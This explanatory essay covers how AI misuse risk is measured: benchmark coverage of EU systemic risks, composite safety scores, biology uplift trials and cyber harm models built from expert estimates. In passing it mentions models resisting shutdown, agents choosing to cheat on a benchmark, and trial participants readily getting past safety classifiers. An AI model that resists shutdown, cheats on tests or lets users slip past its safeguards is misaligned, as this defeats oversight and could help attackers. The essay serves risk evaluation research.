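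The formula also treats prevalence as fixed, but it changes as attackers learn what works. Someone who gets a refusal may rephrase the request or switch to another model, so a weakly defended model will attract more of the requests it handles badly. Researchers can't tell from logs of past conversations how many attackers will arrive once a working jailbreak becomes widely known.

### Which threats have no test

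Severity and prevalence can correct a threat's score only if a benchmark has produced one. To find out which threats lack a score, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared benchmarks with the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act in *Bench-2-CoP*. The code names four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

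The researchers collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, five of which AI companies commonly report. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, an AI model, labelled each question with the abilities and tendencies it tests, using those listed in the code. On a sample of 597 questions, its labels agreed well with those of human experts. The researchers then decided which abilities and tendencies contribute to each systemic risk and added up the questions for each risk.

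| Systemic risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the most direct ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on weapons capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading human oversight |

The last column shows how little the percentages mean. The 88.2% for manipulation comes mostly from ordinary factual questions, which count because a wrong answer might be a "hallucination" (an invented fact). Only 0.3% of the questions are directly about manipulation. Of the 844 questions on loss of control, 813 concern "misalignment", and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model could answer them all correctly and still resist being switched off. The same 1,353 questions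 about lawlessness count towards both weapons and cyber offence.

The totals depend heavily on which benchmarks the researchers included. Prandi and colleagues wanted to know what companies' commonly reported tests cover, so they left out WMDP, which by then had 1,681 questions on biology and chemistry. Including those questions would have raised the number of weapons questions from 17 to about 1,700. The finding is therefore good evidence that popular general benchmarks measure almost nothing about catastrophic risks, but it doesn't show that nobody had written tests for those risks.

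The number of questions is a weak measure of coverage. Gray Swan's cheating benchmark has only 25 scenarios, which would be about 0.01% of this collection, yet watching an agent choose whether to cheat reveals more about loss of control than 813 ethics questions. It would be better to list the steps in a threat model and check which ones have a realistic test. In the case of the novice and the virus, adding 1,000 virology questions would still leave hands-on laboratory work untested.

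Newer benchmarks have filled some of the gaps. ExploitGym has 898 tasks in which agents must carry out real attacks on software. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) adds 21 risks from regulations published between 2024 and 2026, including the theft of AI models and autonomous cyberattacks. Its published comparison of models used 2,680 prompts, which covers many risks but tests each with only eight prompts, two in each of four languages. It also measures whether a model refuses requests about autonomous cyberattacks, so it doesn't test whether an AI system would launch one without being asked.

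### Combining everything into one score

An overall grade has to combine results from very different tests. The *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from the industry group MLCommons, covers hazards from defamation to weapons of mass destruction. MLCommons gives its top grade, "Excellent", to models that break its rules in fewer than 0.1% of responses. A model could therefore break the rules in nine of 10,000 responses and still get the top grade, even if all nine explained weapons of mass destruction rather than defamed someone.

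A dashboard published in September 2026 lets users see what makes up the total score. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the EU's four systemic risks. They tested 18 models on each item in its original form, in several rewordings, and as part of a longer simulated work situation. The original form doesn't count towards the score, because it may have been in the models' training data. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer.

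Users can choose between two overall scores. The average uses every reworded or simulated version of an item, while the "worst case" averages only the lowest score for each item. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Flash both average about 72. In the worst case, Llama falls to 35.8 and Qwen to 49.3. Llama is much less consistent, so someone who rephrases a harmful request is more likely to get an answer from it than from Qwen.

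The worst-case score can penalize a model unfairly, because a rewritten item may no longer test the same harm as the original. A human rater compared 96 rewritten items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of those on manipulation did. If a rewrite makes a request harmless, a model may reasonably answer it and lose marks. Taking the lowest score selects such cases, along with any mistakes by the judge. The worst-case score is also an average over items, so one catastrophic answer among hundreds of refusals hardly changes it.

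Neither view corrects for the weights, which depend on how the benchmarks happen to be grouped. The published figures are consistent with taking a plain average of the tests within each risk, then of the four risks.

| Graded test | Share of the overall score |
|---|---|
| The only test for loss of control | 25% |
| Each of two tests for weapons | 12.5% |
| Each of three tests for cyber offence | 8.3% |
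| Each of eleven tests for manipulation | 2.3% |

The test with the most weight is a set of forced-choice questions about whether the model wants power, resources or survival. It records what a model says about itself, which may differ from what it does. If a company's score for refusing to help with weapons fell by 20 points on one of the two tests, a 10-point improvement on this questionnaire would cancel the loss. The formula counts the two changes equally, though nobody has argued that they are equally important.

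Google's weapons score shows the same problem within a single risk. In the worst-case view, it is 60.9 (B−), the average of 97.2 on direct requests from HarmBench and 24.6 (D−) on SOSBench, which tests requests for help specific enough to be useful in practice. SOSBench is much more relevant to the threat of a novice who needs practical help, and a user who looks only at the average would miss the weakness there.

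Emmerson and colleagues also let users take a model's ability into account, because a careless model can do more damage if it is more capable. With *s* as the safety score, *c* as a general capability score and *w* as a weight that the user chooses, the formula is

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

With w at 0.5, a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets about 57. A weaker model with a safety score of 50 and a capability score of 20 gets about 63, and so counts as safer. That could be right for misuse, since a weak model may be unable to help an attacker even when it complies. But general capability is a poor measure of the specific ability an attack requires. The dashboard shows WMDP results, which measure hazardous knowledge more directly, but leaves them out of the grade.

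The researchers asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard and fill in a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what the score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent.

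## From test scores to what people can do

A benchmark tests a model by itself. In the example of the virus, the novice has to ask the model the right question, notice when the answer is wrong, and then do the work by hand. The model's score doesn't measure any of these steps, so it doesn't show how much uplift the model provides.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a novice has a laboratory problem that people with only the internet solve 12% of the time. With a chatbot, the novice describes the problem well enough 70% of the time, the chatbot then gives correct advice 40% of the time, and the novice carries out correct advice successfully 50% of the time. A novice who relies on the chatbot solves the problem with probability

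0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 14%

which is an uplift of two percentage points. If a newer model gives correct advice 60% of the time, the probability rises to 21% and the uplift to nine points. The model's accuracy has gone up by half, but the uplift has more than quadrupled. With a model that is right only 30% of the time, the novice would do worse than someone using the internet alone. There is no fixed rate for converting a score into uplift.

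The most direct way to measure uplift is to give AI to some people, withhold it from others and compare the results. Two studies published in February 2026 did this for biology and got very different answers.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By early 2025 AI was beating most expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but, as METR (2026) points out, it was still unclear whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial to find out. A METR researcher was among the trial's senior authors. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the trial the largest and longest in-person trial in the field.

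For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

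Participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

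Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its completion rate would have been the higher one. The risk ratio, the AI group's rate divided by the internet group's, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have done anything from cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

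Most of the other measures favoured AI. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, about six days earlier than the internet group, of whom 55.3% succeeded. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. That count can exaggerate the advantage, because someone who never starts a task misses every later step in it, so an early difference can carry through to the end.

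Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than one planned in advance. A modest benefit is still the best guess from the trial as a whole.

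The participants' behaviour helps explain why the benefit wasn't larger. The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but people who used AI more heavily did no better on the cell task. 40% of the group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over time, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

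The novices' lack of hands-on skill was only part of the problem. The models also made mistakes, even though the same generation of models was beating experts on written virology questions. In the DNA task, the AI group submitted its first orders sooner than the internet group but chose the right materials about as often, because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' conversations, also found frequent incorrect advice.

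### Biology at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that Scale AI and SecureBio ran entirely on computers. It used eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test and SecureBio's ABC-Bench. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience worked on longer computer tasks, usually one each, with or without AI. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

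In the study by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy was about 5% for novices without AI and just over 17% for those with it, or about three and a half times as high. This is a large effect, and AI helped on seven of the eight sets. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer and not the percentages.

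| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| ABC-Bench, DNA fragment task | 16.7% | 77.8% | Not reported here |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not reported here |

Long-Form Virology is the exception. The researchers gave all participants the published paper that the task was based on, so no one needed AI to find it. They suggest that this removed most of the benefit of using AI. Uplift can therefore depend heavily on what the comparison group already has.

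The novices often scored lower with AI than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49.2%, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. This is partly a failure of elicitation, since a novice may ask a vague question, reject a correct answer or choose the wrong model. But people can also improve on a model's score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, novices with AI scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%.

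Novices also struggled to tell when they were right. When they said they were 100% confident, those with AI averaged only about 45% accuracy, and those without it about 35%. Overconfidence matters more in a laboratory than on a test, because acting on a wrong answer can waste weeks of work.

These results have weaknesses too. All the written answers came from ten people, so the results are better evidence about the questions than about how novices in general would perform. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison between them is less striking.

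### Why the two results differ

| | Active Site | Scale AI and SecureBio |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Physical laboratory work | Questions and programming tasks |
| Measure of success | Completing three tasks | Accuracy on each problem |
| Participants | 153 | 57, of whom ten answered the written questions |
| Time available | 156 hours over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Success without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
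| Main result | Risk ratio of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Odds ratio of 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. If AI had multiplied the odds of success in the laboratory by 4.16, about 23% of the AI group would have finished, or 17 people instead of four. That is above the upper end of Active Site's interval, about 17%. Multiplying the odds by 2.63, the low end of the other study's interval, would give a completion rate of about 16%, which is within Active Site's interval.

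The tasks account for much of the difference. Someone taking an exam can copy the model's answer, so the result partly measures the model's own performance. In a laboratory, a novice who has the correct answer still has to keep the cells clean and notice when they look unhealthy.

The measures of success also differ. An exam gives credit for each correct answer, so help with any question raises the score. Completing Active Site's core sequence required success at all three tasks, so help with the cells made no difference to that result if the participant then got stuck on the DNA. The chances of success multiply across the tasks, as they do along an attack chain, but here real people carried out the steps.

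User skill may matter too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both studies, suggests that people with some university training in biology could gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Active Site found no sign that biology experience affected how much participants benefited in the cell task. But it had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, so it couldn't compare novices with trained biologists.

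### Why the laboratory trial does not rule out uplift

Active Site had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Outside forecasters also expected more people to finish, predicting 12% without AI and 27% with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results came out.

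Because so few people finished, the trial had little statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have failed to detect even a tripling of the odds about one time in four. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need roughly 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as Active Site had.

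The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would finish, but the trial didn't rule out the effect that they and the researchers expected AI to have. The forecasters predicted that AI would multiply the completion rate by 2.25, and the researchers' plan assumed a factor of 2.15. Both are within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial does count against very large effects, such as a fivefold increase, for novices using those models.

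The internet group's results are also less reassuring than they first appear. More than half of these novices kept cells alive to the required standard with no teacher and no AI, although the researchers had expected this task to depend heavily on skills learned from a mentor. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The cell result partly supports them. But the low completion rates for the other two tasks suggest that inexperience is still a serious obstacle on harder routes, so their argument depends on which route an attacker would choose.

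### Newer models and later trials

Newer models score higher on virology tests than the models in either study. The SecureBio and RAND analysis also found that 2026 models give more accurate advice on the problems that Active Site's participants couldn't solve. A repeat of the trial could show more uplift if novices can follow the better advice, but grading the advice doesn't test whether they can.

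In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, while ten using the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet.

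The plans clearly improved, but none would have worked, and even the best had two critical failures. Mythos Preview had scored 57.4% on a set of virology questions, far above the expert average, but neither the model nor a trained biologist using it could write a complete plan. The model working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures over five attempts, so the biologists added little or nothing on average, though five attempts are too few to be sure.

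A much larger study in July tested people closer to the novice in the threat model. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 non-experts, most with a little relevant education, to write attack plans for fictional characters. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some used only public tools, and others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts rated the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

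The researchers, most of them at Amazon, counted uplift as "material" only if AI produced a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the rating scale, both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Only radiological weapons showed material uplift. Biology did not, even though experts rated the model's instruction as at least expert level in 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans. They report that the model no longer exceeded their thresholds after further training and stronger filters. Because their rule is strict, a model that falls short of it might still provide some help.

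Anthropic described a different kind of exercise in September. Five biologists with PhDs were each paired with an expert in using AI, and each pair had to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The two teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three with general microbiologists, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from which kind of team. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

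Every team used AI, so the exercise didn't measure uplift directly. It does suggest that AI can make up for much of a trained biologist's lack of specialist knowledge, at least when someone else knows how to question the model. In separate tests of the same model, Anthropic found that it got some quantities wrong by as much as a factor of ten. Users who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them into their plans. A complete novice would probably gain less than the generalists did.

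The evidence for uplift in planning and analysis is therefore stronger than it was in February, particularly for people with some training. The evidence about hands-on work has changed much less, because all of these later trials ended with a written document. Planning gains also may not carry over to other threats, since RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* found only limited evidence of uplift in a trial with 157 participants.

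### What the trials leave out

Researchers cannot run a trial with people who want to cause an outbreak. Active Site's participants were volunteers on hourly pay, with a bonus for completing the study. A committed attacker might persist much longer than these volunteers, and someone with a passing interest might give up in the first week. Gupta and colleagues gave their participants a page about the attacker's life and motives, but playing that character for a day is not much like planning a real crime.

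Participants in the laboratory trial also worked alone. They couldn't message anyone for advice or study the subject at home, though a real attacker could do both. A group could divide the work or recruit a trained biologist, who might need AI less but would also be better at catching its mistakes. Measuring a team's uplift requires a trial with teams, because adding up the results of novices who worked separately doesn't account for what they could teach one another.

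Active Site provided the laboratory, equipment and materials. An attacker would have to obtain these without attracting attention, which would lower the chance of success with or without AI. Having to obtain them could still increase the uplift from AI if it proved better at helping people find suppliers than at helping them handle cells. The researchers also separated the tasks and simplified some of them, so completing the core sequence wasn't the same as carrying out a whole project.

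Eight weeks may be too short. The AI group had got further on most steps when the trial ended, and with another two months more of its members might have finished, but the internet group might just as easily have caught up. A longer trial would show which, but it would cost more and the models would be more outdated by the end.

Active Site switched off the models' safety classifiers for its study, so its results apply to the models without that protection. Scale AI and SecureBio left the safeguards on in theirs, and 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. That is a poor result for the safeguards, but it doesn't show that those participants obtained dangerous information, and many of the questions were ordinary biology. The result also dates from 2025, so it may not apply to newer products such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

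The comparison group is also becoming harder to define. Both February studies had to keep their internet-only participants away from the AI summaries that search engines now show by default. Anthropic measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2023, which makes sense for estimating how much AI has added in total. But a novice who can't use Anthropic's newest model today can use a competitor's, so the total may be much larger than the uplift from releasing one more model.

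## Estimating harm from benchmark scores

A human trial can show how much AI raises a person's chance of success, but not how many people will try, how often, or how much damage each success will do. A risk model combines all of these in one calculation. One of the first attempts to use benchmark scores in such a model is about cyberattacks, where analysts have decades of incident records and can count most losses in dollars.

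### Multiplying four factors

For one kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

As an invented example, suppose 100 criminals each try to break into five small companies a year. If 4% of the attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000, there are 20 successes and the yearly harm is $4 million. Now suppose AI draws in 20 more criminals, lets all 120 make six attempts a year, and raises the success rate to 6% and the damage per success to $220,000. No factor rises by more than half, but the yearly harm rises to about $9.5 million, roughly 2.4 times as much, because the increases multiply (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.1).

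The AI's developer can use the same calculation to compare mitigations. Blocking requests to write attack code cuts the success rate, while checking customers' identities and limiting their usage cuts the number of attackers and attempts.

| | No AI | AI, no mitigation | AI with code filter | AI with account checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 120 | 105 |
| Attempts per attacker | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
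| Chance of success | 4% | 6% | 4.5% | 6% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | $220,000 | $220,000 |
| Yearly harm | $4.0 million | $9.5 million | $7.1 million | $6.9 million |

The account checks come out slightly ahead, even though they would not change the model's score on a hacking benchmark. A small error could reverse the order, since the filter would come out ahead if it cut the success rate to 4.3% instead of 4.5%. Errors that affect both options equally matter less. If each success really costs twice as much as estimated, every total doubles and the order stays the same.

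Multiplying averages is correct only if the factors are independent. For example, if the 20 newcomers are beginners who succeed 2% of the time, the harm without mitigation is $8.4 million instead of $9.5 million. The result is also an average, so it doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare enormous ones, as Kaplan and Garrick warned.

### A first attempt with one attack step

The formula doesn't include benchmark scores, so researchers have to estimate how a given score would change each factor. Nobody has data on this, so they ask experts. Expert elicitation is a structured way to do this, usually by collecting separate estimates, letting the experts discuss them, and then collecting estimates again.

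*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot run in March 2025 by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. The pilot covered a single step, creating and deploying malware, in a criminal group's attack on a large company. It used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions that measures each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers picked five puzzles with times between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each one, they asked experts how likely the criminals would be to succeed if that were the hardest puzzle their AI could reliably solve.

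Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts raised that estimate to 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve nearly every task in Cybench.

Only seven experts finished, and the researchers excluded two who had misread the question. The experts had worked in two separate groups, which reached different conclusions. On the fourth puzzle, three experts in one group started at 40%, 55% and 60%, and moved to between 55% and 60% after talking. The two in the other group started at 32% and 35% and both ended at 33%. Discussion narrowed the differences within each group but widened the gap between the groups' averages from about 18 points to 25.

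The first group thought that many criminals have little technical skill, so an AI that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second group thought that competition puzzles are tidy and isolated, while building real malware means handling many connected problems at once. Giving models more puzzles would not settle this disagreement. Murray and colleagues instead recommend tests that come closer to the real harm, such as trials with human participants. Some of the experts also said they had felt nudged to raise their estimate each time because they saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, so part of the upward trend may come from the procedure.

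### Nine scenarios and a worked example

In December 2025 Murray and colleagues extended the method from one step to nine complete scenarios. These range from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a government's best hackers stealing missile designs. The other seven are data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, attacks that knock websites offline, ransomware attacks that lock small and large companies' files until they pay, and sabotage of small and large power utilities. The researchers left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, so the results can't be used to estimate how often AI helps attackers in general.

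They broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or spreading through it. They kept a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. They first estimated each factor for attackers who get no real benefit from AI.

Their published example is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. After preparations that they assume always succeed, the gang has to complete nine steps:

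| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Find the valuable systems | 85% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Collect data | 90% |
| Keep control of the malware remotely | 90% |
| Copy the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt the victim's files | 80% |

Multiplied together, these give a 6.4% chance of success. The yearly harm is then

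10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

The researchers estimate the number of gangs in several steps. They assume that about 700 groups rent ransomware from larger criminal organisations, and judge that about 200 of these have roughly ten members. They estimate that 40% of those 200 target companies of the right size, that 40% of these groups both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the groups doing so break in through software flaws. That leaves about ten gangs, though they consider anything from 1 to 40 plausible.

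They had one outside check, an industry estimate that ransom payments worldwide came to $813 million in 2024. If all of the roughly 3,000 people they believe to be in the business earned as much as these gang members, the total would be about $600 million a year. The two figures are close enough to suggest that the number of successful attacks and the size of the ransoms aren't wildly wrong when taken together, though errors in the separate factors could cancel out.

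### Adding the benchmark scores

Murray and colleagues considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks. They wanted ones that models had not yet saturated, with fixed scoring rules and tasks that could be ranked by difficulty. For these first results they used Cybench and the newer *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which contains 40 flaws from 25 real software systems whose owners pay outsiders to report security problems. In each BountyBench task, an AI agent has to find, exploit or repair a flaw. The risk models use only the finding tasks, which are the hardest.

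Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached took part. For each factor, the experts imagined an AI that could solve a particular benchmark task and every easier one. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. After an online discussion led by experienced forecasters, they gave a second set of estimates. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to supply 50 estimates for a single scenario.

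In discussion, the experts raised points that no hacking test could settle. Some argued that the main barrier to joining the ransomware business is trust, since one large criminal service had required new partners to deposit one bitcoin. Others thought AI would let newcomers manage without such a service.

The human experts covered only the small-company ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, and told it to answer as five specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

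The researchers then combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. Each of the 100,000 runs picked one expert, randomly drew a value for every factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. Using one expert per run preserved any tendency that expert had to guess high or low across all factors. The resulting totals show how much the yearly harm could vary, given what the experts believe.

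### Results

With the AI available in October 2025, expected harm was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks. The October 2025 AI increased expected harm most in the amateur phishing scenario, in which attackers use deceptive emails to get into a victim's accounts.

No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor, partly because the simulated experts thought more frequent attacks would attract the police. If they are right, a mitigation that only made attacks slower or less frequent would miss most of the estimated increase.

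For ransomware against small companies, the simulated experts' answers gave these yearly totals.

| AI available to attackers | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million isn't comparable to the $102 million without AI. The $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution, whose average is higher, while the $102 million comes from multiplying single best guesses.

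In nearly all the scenarios, the spread of possible losses grew as the AI became more capable. In the table, the gap between the low and high estimates widens in dollars, although the high estimate falls from about 200 times the low one to about 96 times. The human experts considering the same scenario gave more weight to extreme losses as the AI improved, but the simulated experts did not. The human experts' shift makes sense because they were describing attacks with tools that nobody had yet seen.

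The human experts also expected AI to add much more harm than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as much. The two groups' probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the quantities are multiplied together. If one estimate is 70% lower than another for both the number of attackers and the number of attempts, its total is 91% lower, an elevenfold difference.

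Murray and colleagues suspect that the simulated figures are too low. Eight of the nine scenarios depend on those figures alone, so the true increases could be much larger. But nobody knows whether the volunteers' figures or the simulated ones are more accurate, and nine volunteers are a small group to treat as the standard.

### Why AI appeared to reduce some risks

Expected harm fell in two scenarios, espionage by a government's best hackers and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of 2025 would hinder its users by giving misleading advice or creating extra work. This could happen to a careless gang, but it is harder to believe of an elite government team, which would presumably stop using a tool that slowed it down. The simulated experts also acknowledged that such a team could limit the problem.

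The fall may instead be an artefact of how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Suppose the number of attackers without AI is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 40. The simulation calculates the average of such a range as

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

which gives 13.5. The long upper tail pulls the average above the most likely value. If a simulated expert then says that with AI the number is still most likely 10, but gives a range of 8 to 12, the average is 10. The estimate has fallen by a quarter, although the expert never suggested that AI would put anyone off.

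Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, even though they could see the original ranges. In the espionage scenario, all four factors fell. A 10% drop in each would cut the total by 34%.

The same flaw probably lowered estimates in scenarios where the total still rose. The researchers could test for this by asking the simulated experts to re-estimate the harm without AI. If the new estimates were lower than the original figures, the method itself would be lowering them.

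### What happens when models pass the test

In October 2025 the best reported result on Cybench was about 55%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 37 of the puzzles. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the puzzles that Anthropic ran, on all ten attempts at each. Within about four months of the December study, a real model had roughly matched the study's hypothetical AI on Cybench. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about leading models.

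Half of the ten factors in the small-company ransomware model depend on Cybench, including the chance of spreading through the network and the cost of recovery. Those factors have now reached the highest values the experts supplied and will stay there however much AI improves. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 100% on Cybench. But on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software, Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview 83%. In the estimate of harm, the factors that depend on Cybench would have the same values for both models.

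Two models can get equal scores on a benchmark because they are equally capable or because the benchmark is too easy to tell them apart. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a dispute in which sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. A risk model that relied on those benchmarks could not have helped settle the dispute.

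The other half of the factors depend on BountyBench, for which published results are patchy. In the original 2025 results, the best score for finding flaws was 12.5%. Stanford AI Lab reported that one group of agents scored much higher on the easier tasks of exploiting flaws (40–67.5%) and repairing them (45–60%). Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page lists ten agents and has results for 28% of the possible agent-task pairs. To update the risk model properly, someone would have to run current models on the flaw-finding tasks.

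Even complete results need some translation. The experts imagined an AI that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty, but real models don't fail in such an orderly way. The top scorer, OpenAI's o3, found five flaws. In the researchers' list of 47, ordered from easiest to hardest, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Murray and colleagues added up those numbers to get 113, then counted up from the easiest task for as long as the running total stayed below that:

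1 + 2 + 3 + … + 14 = 105

The risk model therefore treats o3 as able to find the 14 easiest flaws, although o3 missed 12 of those and found three harder ones. The researchers admit that the procedure is imperfect, and a different rule could have placed o3 at a different level.

Replacing a saturated benchmark is easy if the aim is only to rank models. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which is unrelated to Cybench, tests whether agents can find and repair security flaws, and its top score in early November 2026 was 80.36%. But to use it in the risk model, the researchers would have to ask experts what each level of performance means for each factor, and repeat the exercise when models saturate that benchmark too. If models keep improving at their current pace, the estimates could be out of date before the experts finish.

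### False precision and the case for explicit numbers

A figure such as $102 million a year comes from multiplying a dozen or so judgements, several of which could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Readers may mistake it for a measurement and forget the range. The range covers only uncertainty that the experts recognised, and doesn't allow for the possibility that the formula leaves out something important or that the benchmarks are the wrong ones.

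Some of the benchmarks are clearly a poor fit for what they are used to estimate. Phishing depends on persuading people, which neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests, yet amateur phishing showed the largest increase. The experts also had to use Cybench's puzzles to estimate how AI would affect ransom negotiations. Murray and colleagues chose Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but they concede that the size of a ransom may be unrelated to either benchmark.

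In the models, attackers also improve while defenders don't. The researchers justify this by saying that attackers probably adopt new tools faster. That may be true when the defenders are small companies that are slow to install updates, but it isn't always true of software makers. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly to organisations that would use it to secure their own systems, which gave those defenders a head start. If they repair flaws before criminals get a similar model, the chance of a successful attack could fall as AI improves.

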